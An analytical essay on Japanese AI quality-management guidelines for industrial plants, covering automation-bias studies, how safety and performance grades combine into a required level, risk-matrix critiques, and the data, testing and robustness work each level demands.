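The person and the component can also miss the same thing because the component influences the person. Most of the recent experiments on this come from medicine. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. For each question, the physicians recorded their own answer, then saw one with cited sources from CORA, a language-model system, and could change theirs. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

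CORA clearly helped the physicians, but the physicians were less effective as a check on CORA. The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians had answered 48 of those 92 correctly on their own, but only 31 after seeing CORA's answer, so they stopped about a third of the errors CORA would have made by acting directly. The correlation between their errors and CORA's rose from about 0.15 to about 0.49. They also rejected many of CORA's correct answers. Accepting all of its answers would have given an accuracy of 87.5%.

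Having physicians record an answer first, a common safeguard, was not enough to keep their judgment independent. Much depended on how convincing CORA's mistake looked. When physicians were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought none of the cited sources supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought a source did. The difference is large, though the numbers of cases are small.

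Expertise reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The planted errors were frequent and the AI was simulated, so the figures do not predict what would happen in a clinic. Training in AI may not solve the problem either. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2026 trial in which wrong recommendations lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points despite 20 hours of such training.

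Human judgment held up better in a randomized trial of AI-assisted lung pathology. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that in only 32 observations (0.6%) did pathologists become less accurate after seeing the AI's output. In 12 of these (0.2% of all observations), they had adopted a wrong answer from the AI. Accuracy improved more often than it declined. However, the percentages include observations where the AI was right, so they do not measure the share of AI errors that pathologists caught.

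### What the classes leave out

Defenders of the plant guideline can reply that the avoidability classes describe a system's design and were not meant to measure human performance. They can add that the table gives no discount for the most severe harm and little for serious injuries, so an undeserved discount mostly affects scratches and modest losses. But it can also matter for serious injuries, because a display whose error could seriously injure a worker gets 0.2 even if the engineer reading it has no other evidence.

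Another defence of the human check is that plant engineers know their equipment and have a stake in the outcome. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on automated output) and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks that resembled their real work, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. The very high error rates in some experiments are therefore a poor guide to error rates among plant engineers, though the survey does not show that experts are free of the bias.

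The guideline also requires a team to design the operating process properly, besides testing the component and showing that people and other systems limit how much depends on it. This would answer the objection if it obliged the team to test the person as well. But the Liaison Council considers the requirement about human involvement met once the team has set its quality targets and grades by the procedure. That procedure includes the table, so the discount is part of its own justification.

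The objection is partly right, because the grade does not depend on how good the human check is. One inspector might review ten pipes a day with recent thickness measurements to hand, while another approves 600 photographs a shift with no other information. If the possible harm is the same, the components whose output they check get the same safety grade, and the developers face the same safety requirements.

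A plant could measure the difference with drills like those Bridges recommends for alarms, mixing known misjudgments into the component's ordinary outputs and counting how many the inspector catches. Catching 29 in a row would support a miss rate below 10% with 95% confidence. The test cases would have to be ones the component had actually misjudged, because an inspector who misses only 10% of ordinary faults might still miss 37% of these misjudgments.

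## How the performance grade is set

The performance grade (AIPL) covers component errors such as false alarms. A false alarm rarely hurts anyone, but the owner may well switch off a system that raises thousands of them.

### Good results on average

AIST defines performance as how accurately a component gives the outputs its users expect, on average and over the long term. Its typical examples are forecasts used to stock a shop or make investment decisions. A shop that orders slightly too much milk one day and slightly too little the next loses little if its forecasts are good over the year.

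The Liaison Council tolerates individual false alarms at plants for the same reason, and it also accepts some errors from a component that predicts the thickness of pipe walls. Underestimating the thickness is a performance matter because the plant pays for an unnecessary inspection, while overestimating it is a safety matter because the pipe may leak before anybody measures it.

Developers have to work out what an error would lead to before they can tell whether it affects the safety grade or the performance grade. The timing of an alert, for example, is a safety matter if a late alert would leave no time to prevent an accident, but a performance matter if the owner's worry is that premature alerts will cut production. For a system that tracks wear over several months, the Liaison Council lists mistaking worn parts for sound ones, or the reverse, as a performance item because it assumes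 that existing safety systems protect the plant.

Average profit can also hide a disastrous loss, as in AIST's example of a shop that buys a vast surplus because of its forecast. In such cases the developers need to consider safety as well, and state in the requirements how they want to balance it against performance.

### The three grades

Both guidelines use the same basic criteria.

| Grade | When it applies | Typical case |
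|---|---|---|
| AIPL 0 | Nobody has specified a performance indicator, and the aim of the project is to find one | The project ends as a trial |
| AIPL 1 (best effort) | The project has performance targets, but they are not binding enough for grade 2 | The launch date takes priority, or the developers may improve performance gradually in trial operation |
| AIPL 2 (mandatory) | Meeting certain indicators is essential for running the system, or a strong precondition | A contract states the indicators as a requirement |

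The performance indicators include accuracy, precision and recall. For an alarm system, accuracy is the share of all its judgments that are right, precision is the share of its alarms that are genuine, and recall is the share of real problems it catches.

Under the fourth edition of the AIST guideline, the service provider decides the performance grade or the parties to the development agree on it, without a table of consequences like the one used for safety. In the guideline's sample division of work for a commissioned project, the client says which qualities are essential, the developer proposes a grade and the client reviews it. If a component has several performance targets, the Liaison Council has the team grade each one and apply the highest grade to the component.

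Grade 0 is useful because clients often cannot define a target at the start. A plant owner may want earlier warning of trouble without knowing how early is feasible or how many false alarms the operators would tolerate. A trial can establish both. Someone could abuse this by calling a working system a trial to keep it at grade 0. AIST guards against this by treating each stage of real operation as a development cycle with its own quality goals, even when people supervise the early stages. The Liaison Council similarly tells teams to set goals for the current phase, not for what they hope to achieve later. A component might therefore start at grade 0, move to 1 when it enters supervised use and reach 2 when the owner comes to depend on a particular performance figure.

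The fourth edition of the AIST guideline specifies that the performance figure in a contract must be a condition of acceptance, so that the client could refuse a component that fell short. On that wording, a figure mentioned only as an aim would not lead to grade 2.

### How binding a target is and how high it is

Under the AIST guideline, performance grade 2 means that the target is binding, regardless of how high it is. Suppose one vendor signs a contract to sort recordings of pump noise into "normal" and "worn" with 70% accuracy, while another aims for 99.5% on the same task but promises only its best efforts. The first component gets grade 2 and the second gets grade 1, so the performance grade places stricter requirements on the first vendor's developers even though their target is easier.

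AIST bases the performance grade on whether the client will accept the component if it misses its target, because this question applies to any project. The targets themselves differ between applications. An accuracy of 95% might be excellent for predicting a breakdown months ahead but useless for reading a gauge. A guideline covering every industry would need a separate scale for each use if it graded by the targets.

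The drawback is that an ambitious target can come with modest development requirements. The Liaison Council points out that one would expect a higher grade when the required performance is high, so it also assigns grade 2 when best efforts are acceptable but the target is demanding. It argues that it can do this because it deals only with plants and can have concrete applications in mind. For example, an owner who wants wall-thickness predictions good enough to cut maintenance costs as far as possible may need grade 2 even without a binding figure. The refiner ENEOS used grade 2 for a demanding target in one of the guideline's worked examples.

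The Liaison Council does not say how high a target has to be to count as demanding. The owner and the vendor decide that together, and both may prefer a lower grade because a higher one means extra work, which the owner pays for and the vendor has to do. Two plants could also give different grades to components with identical targets.

The grade is harder to set because a team may have to decide whether a target is demanding before the target has a number. The Liaison Council does not require a numerical target, such as "accuracy above x%", at that stage. The companies can agree on one later, once they have seen the trial results, the available data and the progress of training. If the figure is much higher than expected, it would make sense to revisit the grade.

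Neither guideline lowers the grade for a target that is binding but easy, so the vendor who promised 70% still gets grade 2 at a plant. Setting a grade too high is less serious than setting it too low, because it leads to unnecessary work rather than a poorly built component.

A component can also meet the binding target that grade 2 requires and still perform poorly in the plant. Clients often accept a component if it reaches a certain score on data they supplied. AIST warns that under such a contract the client is responsible for making sure beforehand that the data suit the product. If the client's photographs show only dry pipes in good light, a vendor can meet the target with a component that fails in the rain. AIST also warns developers against training a model on the test data they have been given, which would raise the score without making the component better at its job.

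### Why fewer misses mean more false alarms

The following invented example shows how safety and performance diverge. An early-warning component divides its sensor data into five-minute windows, scores each window for how abnormal it looks, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Of 100,000 windows, covering nearly a year, 100 contain true signs of trouble. The table compares two thresholds for the same model.

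| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Missed warnings (safety) | 1 | 10 |
| False alarms (performance) | about 5,000 | about 500 |
| False alarms per day | about 14 | between 1 and 2 |
| Recall | 99% | 90% |
| Precision | 1.9% | 15.3% |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 99.5% |

The scores of normal and abnormal windows overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. With the low threshold, the component catches 9 more warnings but raises 4,500 more false alarms, or 500 for each extra warning. If an operator spends ten minutes on each false alarm, each extra warning requires about 83 hours of checking. That time may be well spent if a missed warning could wreck a compressor, but it may be wasted if an interlock would stop the compressor in time anyway. The low threshold isn't necessarily safer, because operators who face too many alarms may stop checking them properly.

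Accuracy is a particularly bad guide here because it is higher for the high threshold, which misses ten times as many warnings as the low one. Never raising an alarm would give an even higher accuracy, 99.9%, because only 100 of the 100,000 windows contain any trouble. If a contract required 99% accuracy, the component would get performance grade 2, and the developers could not use the low threshold.

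The Liaison Council lists recall among the indicators that can make a performance target mandatory, but recall depends entirely on misses, which the Council treats as a safety matter for this kind of system. A contract that required 95% recall would therefore raise the performance grade because of a safety measure, without changing the safety grade.

The two grades do not determine which threshold developers should choose. AIST says in its fourth edition that performance is the quality most directly tied to a system's purpose, but that society's demands, which often include safety, normally come before business requirements. Developers may then have to accept less performance than is technically possible, provided it still meets the business need.

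In the example, the team would first decide how many missed warnings the plant can tolerate, then choose the threshold that gives the fewest false alarms within that limit. Suppose the limit is 2 misses and the operators can handle 1,000 false alarms a year. If no threshold meets both conditions, the team needs a model that better separates normal from abnormal windows, or a plant design that depends less on the model. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, while better data or a better model can reduce both.

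### Whether a contract belongs in a safety assessment

A functional safety engineer might object that a contract should not affect this assessment. A binding target can raise the development requirements even though the plant is no more dangerous. If the target concerns false alarms, the extra effort might also go into reducing them instead of preventing accidents.

The plant guideline covers reliability, by which the Liaison Council means that a component does what people expect of it for both safety and productivity. That explains why the guideline includes performance, but the Liaison Council could have included it and still kept the safety and performance requirements separate.

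The same model and the same data have to meet both the safety and the performance requirements. Developers cannot build one part of a model to avoid misses and another to avoid false alarms, so they have to choose a mix of training examples that serves both purposes. AIST gives the example of snow in Tokyo, which falls on only one or two days a year. A self-driving car has to recognise traffic lights in snow, so its developers may include far more snowy pictures than the weather would justify. If the developers of a sales forecast for a Tokyo shop gave snow the same emphasis, the forecast might get worse for all the other days and reduce the shop's average profit.

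The early-warning component presents the same choice. Only one window in a thousand contains a true warning, so a training set with 500 true warnings in their natural proportion would need 500,000 windows. Developers who cannot collect that many can give the warnings extra weight, but this risks more false alarms in ordinary operation. To choose, they need to know about both demands, including any set by a contract.

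A contract can even affect safety directly. If it limits false alarms to 500 a year, the developers in the example have to use the high threshold, and the component misses 10 warnings instead of 1. The Liaison Council's sample targets for early-warning systems include a limit on false alarms, but the target for misses is to reduce them "as much as possible", because plants have few records of past abnormalities to test with. A limit on false alarms is therefore easier to write into a contract and check than a limit on misses, and a vendor whose payment depends on meeting it has a reason to accept more misses.

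This is a good reason for safety assessors to read the contract, but a weaker reason to raise the grade, because more rigorous development does not stop a vendor from choosing the threshold that gets it paid. A binding limit on false alarms would be safer if the contract also set an equally binding limit on misses, even if the plant could test for misses only roughly.

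## How the two grades become one level

The combined level is the higher of the levels that the two grades lead to. As a formula:

combined level = max(*f*(safety grade), *g*(performance grade))

The function *f* maps safety grades 0.1, 0.2 and 1 to Lv 1, Lv 2 and Lv 3, and *g* maps performance grades 1 and 2 to Lv 1 and Lv 2. A safety or performance grade of 0 adds no level.

A component's level is the higher of the two levels its grades call for, because AIST's third edition words each of these levels as a minimum. For example, safety grade 0.1 means "Lv 1 or above" and performance grade 2 means "Lv 2 or above", so Lv 2 is the lowest level that meets both. The levels build on one another, so developers who meet Lv 2 have generally done the work for Lv 1 as well.

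### The twelve combinations

The plant guideline has four safety grades and three performance grades, which combine as follows.

| Safety grade | Performance grade 0 | Performance grade 1 | Performance grade 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No level | Lv 1 | Lv 2 |
| 0.1 | Lv 1 | Lv 1 | Lv 2 |
| 0.2 | Lv 2 | Lv 2 | Lv 2 |
| 1 | Lv 3 | Lv 3 | Lv 3 |

A performance grade can raise the level but never lower it. Only safety grade 1 produces Lv 3, and at a plant that grade comes only from a SIL assessment.

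Compared with a performance grade of 0, a higher performance grade raises the level in only three of eight cells. Two of these are at safety grade 0, and the third combines safety grade 0.1 with performance grade 2. From safety grade 0.2 upwards, the performance grade makes no difference. The safety grade matters more often, raising the level in six of the nine cells where it is above 0.

Lv 2 appears in five cells. In two of them the level comes from the performance grade alone, in two it comes from the safety grade alone, and in the fifth either grade would be enough. Someone who knows only that a component has to meet Lv 2 therefore can't tell whether it could injure a worker or whether its vendor has simply promised a certain accuracy.

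Lowering one grade doesn't lower the level if the other grade still requires it. Suppose a pipe-inspection component has safety grade 0.2 and, because of its contract, performance grade 2. An external safety mechanism would cut the safety grade to 0.1, but the performance grade would still require Lv 2. If the owner instead relaxed the contract to best efforts, the safety grade would still require Lv 2. The component would drop to Lv 1 only if the owner did both.

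AIST's longer safety scale extends beyond the bottom of this grid. For grades 2 to 4, AIST put only a plus sign in the first edition's summary table, meaning it would examine the matter later. In the third edition, AIST still describes these requirements as additions to be worked out, so grade 2, the highest it expects a component to receive, had no finished requirements in that edition. The plant guideline avoids the problem by prohibiting SIL 2 and above.

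### The exception for uniformity of datasets

The combined level applies to seven of the eight internal qualities in the plant guideline. The eighth is uniformity of datasets, which means that each situation appears in the data about as often as it will in operation. For this quality, the Liaison Council keeps the two grades separate. The safety grade leads to S1 or S2, the performance grade leads to E1 or E2, and the developers have to satisfy both. The third edition of the AIST guideline describes these levels.

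| Grade | Track | What developers do |
|---|---|---|
| Performance 1 | E1 | Sample the data for each case without bias and record how they did it |
| Performance 2 | E2 | Also estimate how often each case occurs among all expected events, and check the data against this |
| Safety 0.1 | S1 | Check that there are enough data for dangerous cases, and consider concentrating the training on those that are too rare |
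| Safety 0.2 or 1 | S2 | Also estimate how often each dangerous case occurs and plan the amount of data for it in advance |

The separate tracks reflect how AIST arrived at its list of internal qualities. In the first edition, AIST explains that it began with safety and worked through the possible causes of a misjudgment. Nearly the same list served for performance, because poor performance also consists of individual wrong outputs, only weighted differently. The exception was the balance of the training data, which AIST deliberately ignored for safety. It added uniformity mainly for performance, which skewed data can reduce, as in the Tokyo shop example.

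The two aims conflict most when the danger is very rare. AIST gives the example of an event that occurs once in a million inputs. To include 100 examples of it in the training data while keeping the natural proportions, developers would need 100 million inputs, which is usually infeasible.

Suppose a dangerous event occurs once in every million inputs and always comes with a certain dip in pressure, but about 1,000 harmless inputs per million show the same dip. A model trained on data with these natural proportions to be right as often as possible would classify every input as normal, because a dip is almost always harmless. Its accuracy would be 99.9999%, but it would miss every dangerous event.

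The developers then train a new model on 100 dangerous examples and only 50,000 ordinary inputs, about 50 of which show the dip. Two thirds of the inputs with a dip in this dataset are dangerous, so the new model raises an alarm at every dip. In operation it catches the dangerous event, but it also raises about 1,000 false alarms per million inputs, and its accuracy falls to 99.9%. A plant would probably accept that many false alarms to prevent an explosion, but not to detect a dripping valve.

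Taking the maximum would not work for uniformity because neither track includes the other. A dataset that matches the natural proportions perfectly may contain no dangerous examples, while collecting plenty of them may distort the rest of the data. AIST does not say which track should take priority, but it tells developers who concentrate on rare cases to consider how reduced training on other cases will affect the whole system, especially if E2 also applies.

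The tracks also preserve some information that the combined level loses. The five Lv 2 cells in the grid have five different uniformity requirements, from E2 alone (safety grade 0, performance grade 2) to S2 alone (safety grade 0.2, performance grade 0). This matters if a vendor wants to reuse its paperwork. The Liaison Council says a developer that addresses all the Lv 2 requirements can explain that the component ensures safety grade 0.2 or performance grade 2. If the developer reached Lv 2 only because of a contract, it may never have planned the data for dangerous cases as S2 requires, and it would have to do so before claiming safety grade 0.2.

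### Why not add or average the grades

The grades and levels are ordinal. They have an order but no defined distances, so the step from Lv 1 to Lv 2 may not be the same size as the step from Lv 2 to Lv 3. Taking the maximum uses only the order, whereas sums, products and averages treat the labels as quantities. The table below applies each method to the level numbers for four components.

| Safety grade | Performance grade | Level numbers | Maximum | Sum | Product | Average |
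|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 and 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2 and 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 2 and 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Adding or averaging the grades gives the component with safety grade 1 the same score as one that could cause only minor harm but has a strict contract. Multiplying them is worse, because even the most dangerous component scores zero if it has no performance target.

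The sums also depend on how the levels are numbered. If the three levels were numbered 1, 2 and 5, the first row's sum would rise from 3 to 5 and exceed the last row's 4, although neither component had changed. The maximum would still give the same level in every row.

Taking the maximum means assuming that the two scales line up, so that safety grade 0.2 and performance grade 2 belong at the same level. This assumption is easier to defend as a judgment that the same development work suits both grades than as a claim that they represent equal harm, since an injury and a missed accuracy target have no common measure.

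A stronger objection is that taking the maximum gives no extra weight to a component with two demanding grades. A component with safety grade 0.2 and no performance target gets Lv 2, and so does one with the same safety grade and a binding limit on false alarms. The second is harder to build because its developers have to keep misses down without exceeding the limit, yet both components have the same requirements apart from the uniformity tracks.

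### Objections from research on risk matrices

The grid resembles a risk matrix, a table that combines ratings for frequency and severity into a priority. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, observed that national and international standards had encouraged many organisations to adopt such tables, although there was little rigorous research on whether they improved decisions. The oil and gas industry also uses them, and JPT's *Risk management* describes a search of the industry's papers since 2000 that found 68 that demonstrated a risk matrix and promoted the method as best practice.

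One of Cox's objections is range compression, where very different risks get the same rating. According to the Eight to Late blog post *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly selected pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. The objection applies to the Japanese scheme because damage of 10 million yen and 99 million yen falls in the same severity row, and taking the maximum then discards the lower of the two grades. This does little harm when a team only has to choose among three sets of requirements. It would do more harm if an owner with twenty components used their levels to decide which one to fix first.

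Risk matrices can also rank risks in the wrong order. Eight to Late (2009) explains that a random ranking would be better than the matrix if severe events tend to be rare and mild ones frequent, which is quite common. The plant guideline's safety table can produce such reversals because it leaves out frequency. For example, of two components that only supply information, an error in the first could cause a 20-million-yen leak about once in 100 years, and an error in the second could cause a 5-million-yen leak every month. The expected losses are 0.2 million and 60 million yen a year, yet the first component gets safety grade 0.2 and the second gets 0.1.

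The maximum rule doesn't add reversals of this kind, because it doesn't estimate a quantity such as expected loss. If both of a component's grades are at least as high as another's, its level is at least as high. But using the levels to rank components by danger would be misleading. For example, a harmless component with a binding contract gets Lv 2, while one that could scratch a worker gets Lv 1 if its performance target is only best-effort.

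*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) lists 24 problems, including arithmetic on ordinal ratings, and recommends fully quantitative methods instead. Taking the maximum of the two grades avoids such arithmetic. The one-step reduction for an external safety mechanism comes closer to arithmetic, because every suitable mechanism lowers the level by one step, however much risk it removes. A quantitative method would need failure rates, which developers of a new machine-learning component rarely have.

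People also differed widely in how they understood verbal descriptions, even when they had specific guidelines, according to research by Budescu, Broomell and Po cited in Eight to Late. The yen thresholds leave less room for interpretation than phrases such as "damage that the company cannot ignore" or a "demanding" performance target.

Because the rule takes a maximum, grading errors tend to raise the level, and so add work, when the two grades are close. Suppose both grades should lead to Lv 1, and a team independently sets each one step too high 10% of the time and one step too low 10% of the time. The level is too high if either grade is too high, which happens 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²), and too low only if both grades are too low, which happens 1% of the time. When one grade is far above the other, understating the higher grade alone can lower the level. For example, if the correct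 grades are 0.2 for safety and 0 for performance, understating the safety grade by one step lowers the level from Lv 2 to Lv 1.

Julian Talbot (2018) accepts that risk matrices can give misleading ratings when their users are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda. He defends them because they bring some consistency and prompt discussion, which he thinks is sometimes more useful than the rating. This defence suits the Japanese scheme well while the owner and the vendor are setting the two grades, since they have to discuss what a misjudgment would do and which targets are essential. It is weaker for anyone who later sees only the combined level.

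### Fairness and privacy

AIST's own rule uses more than two grades. Its first edition already had a fairness grade from 0 to 2. Grade 2 applies if the law or an equivalent social guideline requires fair treatment, or if a product handles personal data and its output directly affects people's rights. Grade 1 covers weaker cases, such as a product whose fairness may have to be explained to gain public acceptance.

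The fairness grade is a third term in the maximum, and unlike the performance grade, it can lead to Lv 3. In the third edition, AIST asks for Lv 3 for dataset coverage at fairness grade 2, because biased data are an important cause of unfairness. In the first edition's summary table, AIST instead assigned Lv 3 to maintaining quality during operation.

By the third edition there was also a privacy grade from 0 to 2, but AIST put the privacy requirements in a separate chapter instead of adding a fourth term to the maximum. AI security has no grade, and developers do a risk assessment for it. The Japan AI Safety Institute's draft *Data quality guide* (2025) reproduces all five external qualities.

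AIST's definitions mostly support the Liaison Council's decision to drop fairness for components that assess equipment rather than people. If a component detects one type of mechanical defect better than the others, AIST sees no need to make it worse at that type just to equalize performance. AIST also treats the need for protective devices to work for people of every gender and build as a safety requirement, so that nobody achieves equality by making some people less safe.

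The Liaison Council says fairness may need consideration if the data include images, video or conversations of employees. The guideline does not cover privacy, cybersecurity, or legal and ethical issues. Suppose a component judges from video whether operators are too tired to work, and has safety grade 0.1 and performance grade 1. The plant guideline's grid gives it Lv 1. If its output decided who could work a shift, AIST's fairness grade would probably be 2. Under the third edition, the developers would then need at least Lv 2 for analysing the problem and designing the data, and Lv 3 for the coverage of datasets.

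## What each level requires of developers

A component's combined level determines how rigorously its developers must work on each of its internal qualities. AIST's third edition lists nine qualities in five groups: problem and data design, data, model, software and operation. The plant guideline has eight because AIST's first edition had no separate quality for data adequacy, which concerns wrong labels, stale data and tampering. The table summarises the third edition.

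| Internal quality | Lv 1 | Added at Lv 2 | Added at Lv 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Problem and data design** | | | |
| Problem analysis | Record the main causes of poor quality and design the data around them | Analyse risks to the whole system systematically and record the reasons for tracking each feature | Study earlier analyses of similar systems and use a method such as fault-tree analysis |
| Data design | Define cases for the main risk factors and their combinations | Cover pairs of values for especially important risk factors | Set a coverage criterion, such as pairs or triples, to suit the use and the severity of the risk |
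| **Data** | | | |
| Coverage | Collect enough unbiased data for each case | Estimate how often each case occurs and check the variety within it | Measure the coverage within each case |
| Uniformity | E1 and S1 | E2 and S2 | None (safety grade 1 also leads to S2) |
| Adequacy | Set rules for labels and outliers in advance | Control differences between labellers and consider ways to detect tampering | Analyse the risks from labelling and tampering, and double-check or audit outsourced work |
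| **Model** | | | |
| Correctness | Decide before validation how to treat misses and false alarms | Fix the pass criteria before validation and test with extra data | Test the whole system, especially on risky cases |
| Stability | Record the techniques used against overfitting | Record the results of tests with slightly altered data | Give a formal guarantee for data outside the datasets |
| **Software** | | | |
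| Reliability | Choose reliable software and record how | Test it, and use software of SIL 1 or equivalent if possible | Check that the software meets SIL 1, or a higher SIL if the system needs it |
| **Operation** | | | |
| Maintaining quality | Plan how to respond if quality drops | Monitor misjudgments and retest before each update | Secure the means of monitoring and stop harmful automatic updates |

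### Analysing the problem

Developers first decide which features of the situation to track. AIST calls them attributes. For a component that judges photographs of pipes, one attribute might be the weather, with the values dry, rain and snow.

Developers cannot track every detail, but one they overlook may be missing from both the training data and the tests. AIST suggests tracking differences that change the correct answer, that the specification mentions, or that are likely to affect performance, such as backlighting. Developers can usually leave other variation, such as the many ways of writing the digit 8, to training if they have a large enough random sample.

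At Lv 1, developers examine and record the main causes of poor quality. At Lv 2, they analyse the risks to the whole system, decide which ones need countermeasures, and link those risks to attributes of the input. They also study what makes the environment difficult for machine learning. At Lv 3, they review their own and other people's earlier analyses and apply an engineering method such as fault-tree analysis.

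A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works back to its causes. If the event is a corroded pipe leaking before anyone inspects it, the component must have passed the pipe and the engineer must have confirmed the decision. The component might pass it because of glare from water, a dirty lens or paint over the rust, and these causes suggest attributes to track. Glare could also mislead the engineer, who sees the same photograph, so the tree shows that one cause can defeat both safeguards.

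AIST acknowledges that finding risk factors is mostly trial and error. It recommends starting from existing lists, such as NASA's 26 generic hazards, and adding experience from similar systems, users' knowledge and results from trials. Developers can hardly measure how complete the list is, and AIST says that inspection by human experts may be the only way to confirm that it is complete. Developers who miss a situation at this stage may not discover it until the final system test or when the component is in use.

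### Choosing which combinations to cover

The number of combinations grows quickly with each added attribute. In AIST's example, a shop's sales forecast has five attributes, with 5, 5, 7, 4 and 2 values. That makes 1,400 combinations, although AIST counts 700, apparently leaving out the last attribute. Developers can rarely collect enough data for every combination, so they need a rule for choosing among them.

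Pair-wise coverage is one such rule, borrowed from software testing. Every value of each attribute must appear at least once with every value of every other attribute. For the shop, 35 well-chosen combinations are enough.

In a smaller, invented example, the pipe component has four attributes: surface (painted, bare, galvanised or stainless), weather (dry, rain or snow), light (day or night) and condition (sound or corroded). These give 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations. The 12 test cases below cover every pair of values.

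| Surface | Dry | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painted | Day, sound | Night, sound | Day, corroded |
| Bare | Night, sound | Day, corroded | Night, corroded |
| Galvanised | Day, corroded | Night, corroded | Night, sound |
| Stainless | Night, corroded | Day, sound | Day, sound |

Fewer than 12 cases would not work, because surface and weather alone form 12 pairs and each photograph can show only one of them.

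Pair-wise coverage can miss failures that occur only when three conditions combine. The table includes painted pipes in rain, painted pipes with corrosion and corroded pipes in rain, but no corroded painted pipe in rain. If the model can't detect rust under wet paint, it could still pass all 12 tests and then miss such pipes in operation. The 12 cases leave out 29 of the 76 possible three-condition combinations. Covering all 76 takes at least 24 cases, half of the full set.

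At Lv 1, developers define cases for the main risk factors and their combinations. The Lv 2 requirement is narrower than full pair-wise coverage because it applies only to particularly important risk factors. If corrosion is the only such factor, developers must combine it with each of the nine values of the other attributes, which takes as few as four cases. If they have identified corrosion in rain as a combined risk factor, they must pair it with every surface, including the painted pipe. Whether Lv 2 testing catches this failure therefore depends on the problem analysis.

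At Lv 3, developers choose a coverage criterion on engineering grounds and can make it stricter for some risks than for others. The criterion covers only the attributes that developers have listed. Each case also needs more than one photograph, because a model that recognises one corroded pipe in the rain may miss another.

### Collecting and labelling the data

Developers must then find enough data for each case. If they can't, they may loosen the coverage criterion, even at Lv 1, but they must record what the system integration tests must check instead. So a component can meet the level even if its training data lacks a rare case, as long as somebody later tests the whole system for that case.

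At Lv 2, developers also look for hidden bias within each case. If all the photographs of corroded pipes in the rain came from one plant, the model might learn to recognise that plant's background instead of the corrosion. At Lv 3, they use an indicator of coverage, such as a check for unexpected correlations in the data.

Labels can be inconsistent even when the photographs are good. One worker may label a rust stain as corrosion while another ignores it. At Lv 1, workers follow a common standard or double-check the labels. At Lv 2, developers document how much variation they accept and how they settled doubtful cases.

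### Fixing the criteria for correctness

Correctness means a model gives the expected answers on the data collected for training, validation and testing. Developers compare candidate models on validation data and then test the chosen model on separate test data. At Lv 1, they must decide before validation how to handle false negatives and false positives. At Lv 2, they must also set the validation methods and criteria, such as a minimum accuracy, in advance.

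The order matters because a team that has already seen the results can choose a measure on which the model does well. The early-warning component described earlier had 99.5% accuracy at its high threshold but missed 10 of 100 true warnings. A team could pass it by setting a 99% accuracy criterion afterwards, but the component would have failed if the team had first limited misses to 2 in 100.

AIST does not say how strict the criteria must be. A team could therefore meet this Lv 2 requirement with a lax limit, as long as it set the limit early enough, though Lv 2 would make that choice visible.

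Developers at Lv 2 also test with additional data, such as rotated or darkened copies of photographs. If possible, they analyse what happens inside the model, for example by measuring neuron coverage, which reflects how many of a network's units the test inputs activate. This measure is a questionable guide to quality. AIST itself cites research in which neuron coverage had little correlation with resistance to deliberately misleading inputs and accuracy could be poor despite high coverage. At Lv 3, developers also test the whole system, concentrating on risky cases.

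### Stability and the formal guarantee

A stable model behaves as expected on inputs outside its datasets. A model can be unstable because it overfits or because a tiny change in the input alters its output.

At Lv 1, developers record which standard techniques they used against overfitting, such as cross-validation and regularisation. In cross-validation, they repeatedly train the model on one part of the data and check it on the rest. Regularisation discourages extreme weights, which makes the model less likely to memorise examples.

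At Lv 2, developers add small disturbances to the data and record how the model responds. Random noise imitates a dirty lens, but it rarely produces the most damaging change. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to cause an error. Searching for these inputs is useful even at a plant that expects no attack, because it shows how small a change can cause an error.

AIST made these requirements stricter in its fourth edition. It now recommends noise tests at Lv 1 and requires developers at Lv 2 to record how well the model resists adversarial data. It names two tools for this, Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Foolbox.

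At Lv 3, both editions require a guarantee. One approach is to calculate a safe radius around an input, within which no change can alter the model's answer. Exact calculation requires so much computation that it works only for networks of limited size, according to AIST's third edition. Approximate methods can handle larger networks but may underestimate the radius.

Randomised smoothing gives a probabilistic guarantee. The system adds random noise to an input many times and returns the model's most frequent answer. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*, and the most frequent answer has a probability of at least *p*, which is above one half. The smoothed answer then stays the same for every change smaller than

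*R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. Developers estimate *p* by repeated sampling, so the guarantee holds only with a stated level of confidence. More noise can enlarge the radius, but it also makes the model less accurate.

With *σ* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, the radius is about 0.58. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. A shadow that lowers a tenth of these values by 0.2 changes the image by about 24.5, more than 40 times the radius, so the guarantee would cover faint noise but not an ordinary shadow.

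AIST described the techniques for Lv 3 as still at the research stage in 2022 and again in December 2023. Its third edition also mentions an upper bound on a model's error rate over all inputs, including unseen ones, but says that estimates of this bound are not yet accurate. Since December 2023, better methods may have extended guarantees to larger networks and larger disturbances.

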